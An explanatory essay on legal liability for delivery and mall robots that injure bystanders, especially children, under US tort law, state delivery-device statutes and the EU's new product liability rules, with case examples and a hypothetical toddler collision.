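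Most US courts use some form of risk-utility test for design defects. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. For a robot, the alternative might be a padded corner or a lower speed near people. In California, under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps a bystander considerably, because the maker holds most of the evidence.

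Makers also have to allow for misuse they could have predicted. The 2016 mall collision in Palo Alto and years of research on children who block and hit robots make it hard for a maker to argue that such encounters were unforeseeable. An adult who is hurt while riding on a delivery robot at night for a bet has a much weaker case.

### Who can be sued

| Party | Usual basis for a claim | Main difficulty for the claimant |
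|---|---|---|
| Maker | Defective design, or negligence | Showing that a safer design was practical |
| Software supplier | Defective component | Software's status as a product is unsettled in the US |
| Operating company | Careless routing, speed, maintenance or supervision | The company holds the robot's records |
| Remote supervisor | Careless monitoring | There may have been only a second to react |
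| Mall or other venue | Failure to keep the premises reasonably safe | Showing that the venue should have known of the danger |
| Delivery platform | Carelessness, or control over the operator | The platform may only have passed on an order |

One company often fills several of these roles. Avride, for example, makes delivery robots and runs a fleet of them. An employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so a claimant rarely needs to sue the remote supervisor personally. If each supervisor watches too many robots to notice a child, the better claim is against the company that set the staffing level.

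A robot with faulty software is still a physical product, so uncertainty about whether software counts as a product matters mainly when the claimant wants to sue the software supplier separately. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill that would classify chatbots as products (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Under the bill, providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. But their duty would be to prevent injury to "a user", so a robot law that copied this wording would not cover bystanders.

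Platforms can point to laws such as the Washington State Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2023), under which someone who only arranges and dispatches a robot is not its operator. That definition determines who has the operator's duties under that law. It doesn't expressly protect a platform from a negligence claim if, for example, the platform kept sending orders to a fleet it knew was hitting people.

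Sometimes the claimant cannot tell which of these parties made the mistake. *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (Casey, 2020) quotes a former head of the US road safety agency, who predicted a crash in which nobody could determine "who or what was at fault". The title plays on res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that allows a jury to infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it. The doctrine might apply if a robot drives over a motionless child, but probably not if it collides with a running child, since that can happen without anyone being careless.

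### Children, parents and attractive nuisance

A defendant may argue that the injured person was partly to blame, and most US states reduce compensation if that is proven. Courts compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. The Restatement treats children under five as incapable of negligence, and some states set the age at seven. A company therefore cannot reduce a toddler's compensation by arguing that the toddler ran at the robot, but it could argue that a twelve-year-old who kicked the robot was partly to blame.

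Most states do not count a parent's carelessness against the child either. In some, however, a jury can assign part of the blame to the parent, and the company then pays only its own share.

The attractive nuisance doctrine may seem made for a machine with a face that plays music. It grew out of accidents on railroad turntables. In Sioux City & Pacific Railroad v. Stout (1873), the US Supreme Court upheld compensation for a six-year-old who had been playing on one. Under the usual modern version, an occupier of land is liable to a trespassing child if all of these are true:

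1. The occupier knows or has reason to know that children are likely to trespass there.
2. Something artificial on the land poses an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury to them.
3. The children are too young to realize the danger.
4. Removing the danger would be a small burden compared with the risk.
5. The occupier failed to take reasonable care.

A robot charging in an unfenced yard where children climb on it could meet these conditions. A robot moving along a sidewalk fits them poorly, because the child is not trespassing and the company doesn't occupy the land. In a mall, the child is normally a lawful visitor to whom the mall already owes reasonable care, so the doctrine adds nothing. Courts have also tended to reject such claims over moving trains, reasoning that even children recognize the danger, but that reasoning would be weak for a slow robot with friendly eyes.

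A company that draws children into danger can also be liable under ordinary negligence law. In Schwartz v. Helms Bakery (1967), a car hit a four-year-old who was on his way to a bakery truck, and California's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the bakery because its business drew children into the street. A company whose robot attracts children has to take more care for the same reason, particularly if it gave the robot eyes and a voice to make people like it.

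### What delivery robot laws require

State laws on personal delivery devices set some of the rules that a claimant can accuse a company of breaking. At least 23 states had such a law by the end of 2022, according to Supply Chain Dive. *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (Clemens, 2026), a blog post that favors wider deployment, points out that sidewalk robots fall outside federal motor vehicle safety law, which leaves a gap in national oversight.

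The table applies the separation formula to several legal speed limits, assuming a robot that reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s².

| Place | Sidewalk speed limit | Weight limit without cargo | Gap needed to stop before a child running at 3 m/s arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 12 mph (5.4 m/s) | 550 lb (249 kg) | 16.9 m |
| New Hampshire | 10 mph (4.5 m/s) | 80 lb (36 kg) | 13.2 m |
| Georgia, under a bill passed in 2026 | 7 mph (3.1 m/s) | 500 lb (227 kg) | 8.4 m |
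| Washington | 6 mph (2.7 m/s) | under 120 lb (54 kg) | 7.0 m |
| Japan | 6 km/h (1.7 m/s) | limits on size instead | 4.1 m |

Georgia's new limit is almost equal to the 3.1 m/s used in the fast crash tests, in which a blow to a child's chest carried a high risk of serious injury. Pennsylvania's limit is 1.7 times as high, so the same robot would hit a stationary child with three times the energy. The tests did not measure injury risk anywhere near that speed. A robot at Pennsylvania's speed and weight limits would also have about 18 times the kinetic energy of one at Washington's, which matters most if it pins someone against a wall.

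These are upper limits, and a company whose robot drives through a crowd at 12 mph can still be negligent. Most sidewalk robots are much slower. PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device* lists Avride as authorized in Philadelphia, and Avride gives its robots' top speed as 5 mph.

Pennsylvania classifies the robots as pedestrians. For up to the first 180 days, an operator normally has to stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. After that, remote monitoring is enough. A robot at the speed limit would cover 30 feet in 1.7 seconds. Towns can ban the robots only where they find a hazard, and they must consult the company first, according to Justia's *Section 8517* (2020).

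The duty to give way also varies by state. The Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2024) requires robots to yield to pedestrians. Washington's rule also covers bicycles, according to GeekWire's report on its signing. In Pennsylvania, a robot must yield to pedestrians and cyclists or "safely navigate around" them, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. A company could argue that passing 30 cm from a toddler counts as navigating safely, whereas a required distance would settle the question. The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* gives robots a pedestrian's rights and responsibilities but does not separately require them to yield to people on foot.

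All four states require $100,000 of liability insurance. Pennsylvania's minimum applies to each incident, as Counsel Stack's *75 Pa. Cons. Stat. § 8519* shows. Florida and Virginia refer to damages from the "combined operations" of a company's robots, so one $100,000 policy might cover an entire fleet. Hoodline's *Austin Cyclist Sues Avride, Inc. Over Collision with Autonomous Robot* (2025), an AI-assisted local report, describes a Texas cyclist's claim for more than that minimum, $250,000, over a collision in September 2024. Lifelong care for a child with a brain injury can cost millions, which a small company may not have.

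Laws can also make evidence easier to obtain. Washington requires companies to report injuries to local police within 48 hours. The City of Auburn's municipal code requires the operator to hand over all video and logs of an incident that injured someone within 24 hours. In Pennsylvania, each robot must display an identification number and a telephone number for accidents and insurance claims, according to Justia's *Section 8518* (2020). But a parent with an injured child may not read either number before the robot drives away.

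Japan controls more of the risk before an accident happens. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has recognized "remotely operated small vehicles", which may be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high, and may travel no faster than 6 km/h. They must follow pedestrian rules, give way to people on foot and have an emergency stop button. The company must notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, at least a week before it starts operating them. Many delivery robots can travel faster than the limit, but a claimant doesn't have to prove that 12 mph (19 km/h) was too fast, because the law already prohibits it.

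### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a law from 1985. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", left products placed on the market that day under neither law, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

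Under the directive, anyone injured by a defective product can claim compensation, whether or not they bought or used it, and without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, so a bystander can sue the supplier of a faulty person detector as well as the robot's maker. A company that builds robots for its own use, as some delivery companies do, also counts as a manufacturer. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. The directive does not cover a mall that only hires a robot, but the family can still sue the mall for negligence under national law.

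Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text adopted before publication, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of its intended users. The reference to intended users might not help a toddler who is only passing the robot. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, partly fill this gap because they base the test on what "the public at large" may expect and include the foreseeable behavior of children. They also state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

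A robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its internet connection can be defective, even though the manufacturer is not responsible for the internet service. This matters for any robot that depends on a remote supervisor.

The new rules on evidence may matter most to bystanders. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but there are several aids:

- If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's video. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect.
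- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may limit this defense. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew. A maker that underestimated how fast children run could not defend itself by claiming that it had never seen the kindergarten sprint study.

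Makers remain responsible for software they control after the sale, including updates. A large enough update counts as a substantial modification, which in effect creates a new product and could bring an old robot under the new directive. Otherwise, robots already in service stay under the 1985 rules. The passengers hurt on the Tallinn bus in October 2026 would therefore have to prove a defect without the new directive's presumptions, although running a red light looks very much like an obvious malfunction.

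Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. But that country's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, is due to apply directly in all member states from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January. It covers what makers must do before selling a machine, including assessing reasonably foreseeable misuse. Autonomous mobile machines must work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles around them, or do both if needed. Outside bodies must assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", but makers could dispute whether this includes a person detector that no longer changes after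 training.

If a robot does not meet one of the regulation's safety requirements and hurts a bystander in the way that requirement was meant to prevent, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The regulation does not itself compensate anyone.

### The Jersey City cyclist

On October 22, 2025, an Avride delivery robot entered the bike lane in front of Conor Shannon as he cycled home on Varick Street in Jersey City. He went over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). A witness, Sarah Ahern, told News 12 New Jersey that the robot pulled directly into his path and then tried to finish its delivery (*New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot 'hit-and-run'*, 2026). She blocked it with her leg and photographed it.

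Shannon's law firm, Davis, Saperstein & Salomon (2026), is pursuing claims against Avride, which made the robot, and Uber, whose delivery service used it. Despite its headline, News 12 New Jersey reported only that Shannon had hired a lawyer to sue. Four days later, his lawyer, Adam Lederman, said he had not yet filed the lawsuit. In mid-July, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) still described Shannon as planning to sue. New Jersey generally gives injured people two years to sue, so he has until October 2027. Avride has declined to discuss the crash but says its robots strictly follow traffic laws.

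New Jersey has no uniform rules for delivery robots, according to NJDOT BPRC, the state's bicycle and pedestrian resource center. Shannon's simplest argument would be ordinary negligence, because even a pedestrian should not step off the curb right in front of a bicycle. A cyclist traveling at 5 m/s needs about 8 m to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking of 4 m/s². If the robot's video shows that it pulled out 3 m ahead of him, he could not have stopped in time. If it was already in the lane when he was 20 m away, a jury might blame him partly or even mostly. Under New Jersey law, his compensation would fall by 20% if he were 20% to blame, and he would get nothing if he were more than half to blame.

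He could also claim that the design was defective because the robot failed to check the bike lane or misjudged his speed. Avride did not help its position by stating on its website that collisions with people were "out of the question". The claim against Uber looks harder, unless its records show that it influenced the robot's route or knew of similar problems.

Lederman accuses the companies of testing robots on the public and expects their documents to show that the companies need real encounters to make the robots safer. Learning from use is not negligent in itself, but it is much harder to defend if a company knew its robots often misjudged bicycles and still ran them beside a busy bike lane.

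Lederman also suggested that this might be the first reported serious injury from a delivery robot, but the Austin suit alleges an earlier one. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant has sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down at an Arizona State University garage in fall 2023. She is very likely the employee in the police report on Starship's campus collision, since the time, place and job match.

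### A toddler and a robot that met every standard

A hypothetical mall robot complies with ISO 13482 and UL 3300 and moves at 1.2 m/s. Its maker used the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s to calculate the separation distance, so the robot brakes when a person is 1.9 m away. A two-year-old runs straight at it at 2.5 m/s, in full view. With the usual reaction time and brakes, the robot is still moving at about 0.5 m/s when they collide. The child falls and suffers a serious head injury. To stop in time, the robot needed to start braking when the child was 2.6 m away.

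In the United States, the parents would probably get the case against the maker to a jury. They can point to an alternative design that changes one number in the software and makes the robot brake 0.7 m earlier. The maker can reply that a larger gap would make the robot stop constantly in a busy mall, and a jury might accept this. The mall may also be liable if it ran the robot beside a play area on a Saturday afternoon. A remote supervisor is hardly to blame, because they had about half a second between the start of the robot's response and the collision.

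Complying with safety law would help the maker's defense but not decide the case. Under the Restatement, a product that violates a safety law is defective with respect to the risks the law addresses, but obeying the law is only evidence in the maker's favor. Following industry practice carries even less weight. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning, and Judge Hand held their owner responsible even though most tugs had no such radios, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

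States treat compliance with safety standards differently. In Sullivan v. Werner Company (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a decision to keep out evidence that a scaffold met industry standards, because the issue was the product's design and not the maker's diligence. Florida presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with relevant government safety rules. Complying with a voluntary ISO or UL standard would not normally trigger that presumption by itself.

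In the EU, the parents' claim would probably succeed, because the public can reasonably expect a mall robot to stop for a child running toward it in plain sight. A maker is exempt if a legal requirement caused the defect, but no law required this company to use 1.6 m/s. The company also could not reduce the child's compensation by blaming an inattentive parent, because the directive makes it fully liable to the victim even when a third party contributed to the harm. National law may let the company recover some of the money from the parent.

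Compliance shows that the maker followed a recognized process and that the robot passed its tests, but those tests may not have included a running child, and 1.6 m/s may not have been a sensible assumption in a mall. A maker that wants to rely on its certificate in court should be able to explain why it chose each such number.

The parents' case would be weaker if the robot had stopped before the child ran into it. They would then need to show a different defect, such as a hard corner at the height of a toddler's head. If the robot were also padded, they might receive no compensation from anyone, even though the child would not have been hurt if the mall had no robot.

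### Strict liability or fault

Under full strict liability, the company would pay whenever its moving robot hurt someone, even if the robot had no defect. American product liability law and the EU directive are narrower because both require a defect. US design-defect cases come especially close to negligence, because juries usually weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk.

The main argument for strict liability is that the company chooses where the robot goes, earns money from it and can insure against accidents, while the bystander agreed to nothing. In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell added that a negligence rule encourages companies to operate carefully but gives them little reason to operate less, because a careful company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. Strict liability makes the company pay for those accidents too, which gives it a reason to cut riskier trips,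 such as a route past an elementary school.

One argument for making companies liable only when they are at fault is that if they always paid in full, cyclists and other adults would have less financial reason to be careful around robots. A fault rule also gives companies a known standard of care that they can meet to avoid liability. Strict liability for robots alone could also push deliveries back to mopeds and cars, whose drivers often pay only if they are at fault. A car can do far more damage than a 25 kg robot.

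The argument about careful bystanders fails for toddlers, because a two-year-old doesn't respond to legal incentives. Parents do, but they already have a much stronger reason to protect their child than the risk of losing compensation.

The choice between strict liability and a fault rule also affects whether a maker studies people other than its expected users. Suppose a $200,000 study of how children approach its robots would prevent one injury costing $500,000. Under strict liability, the maker saves $300,000 by doing the study. Under a fault rule, it might estimate only a 30% chance that a court would blame it for not knowing what the study would have shown. Skipping the study then has an expected cost of $150,000, less than the price of the study.

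A fault rule can even give makers a reason to avoid learning about dangers. Records of near misses with children help engineers, but they also help a claimant prove that the maker knew of the danger. Courts can limit this incentive by asking what a careful maker should have known, and the EU directive's test of accessible knowledge has a similar effect. Strict liability removes most of the advantage of not knowing, because the maker pays either way.

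Strict liability seems the better rule for young children hit by a moving robot. Older children and adults could receive less compensation if they were clearly at fault, so that cyclists, for example, would still have a reason to brake. The required insurance would have to rise well above $100,000, since a company that cannot pay for a serious injury has little financial reason to prevent one.
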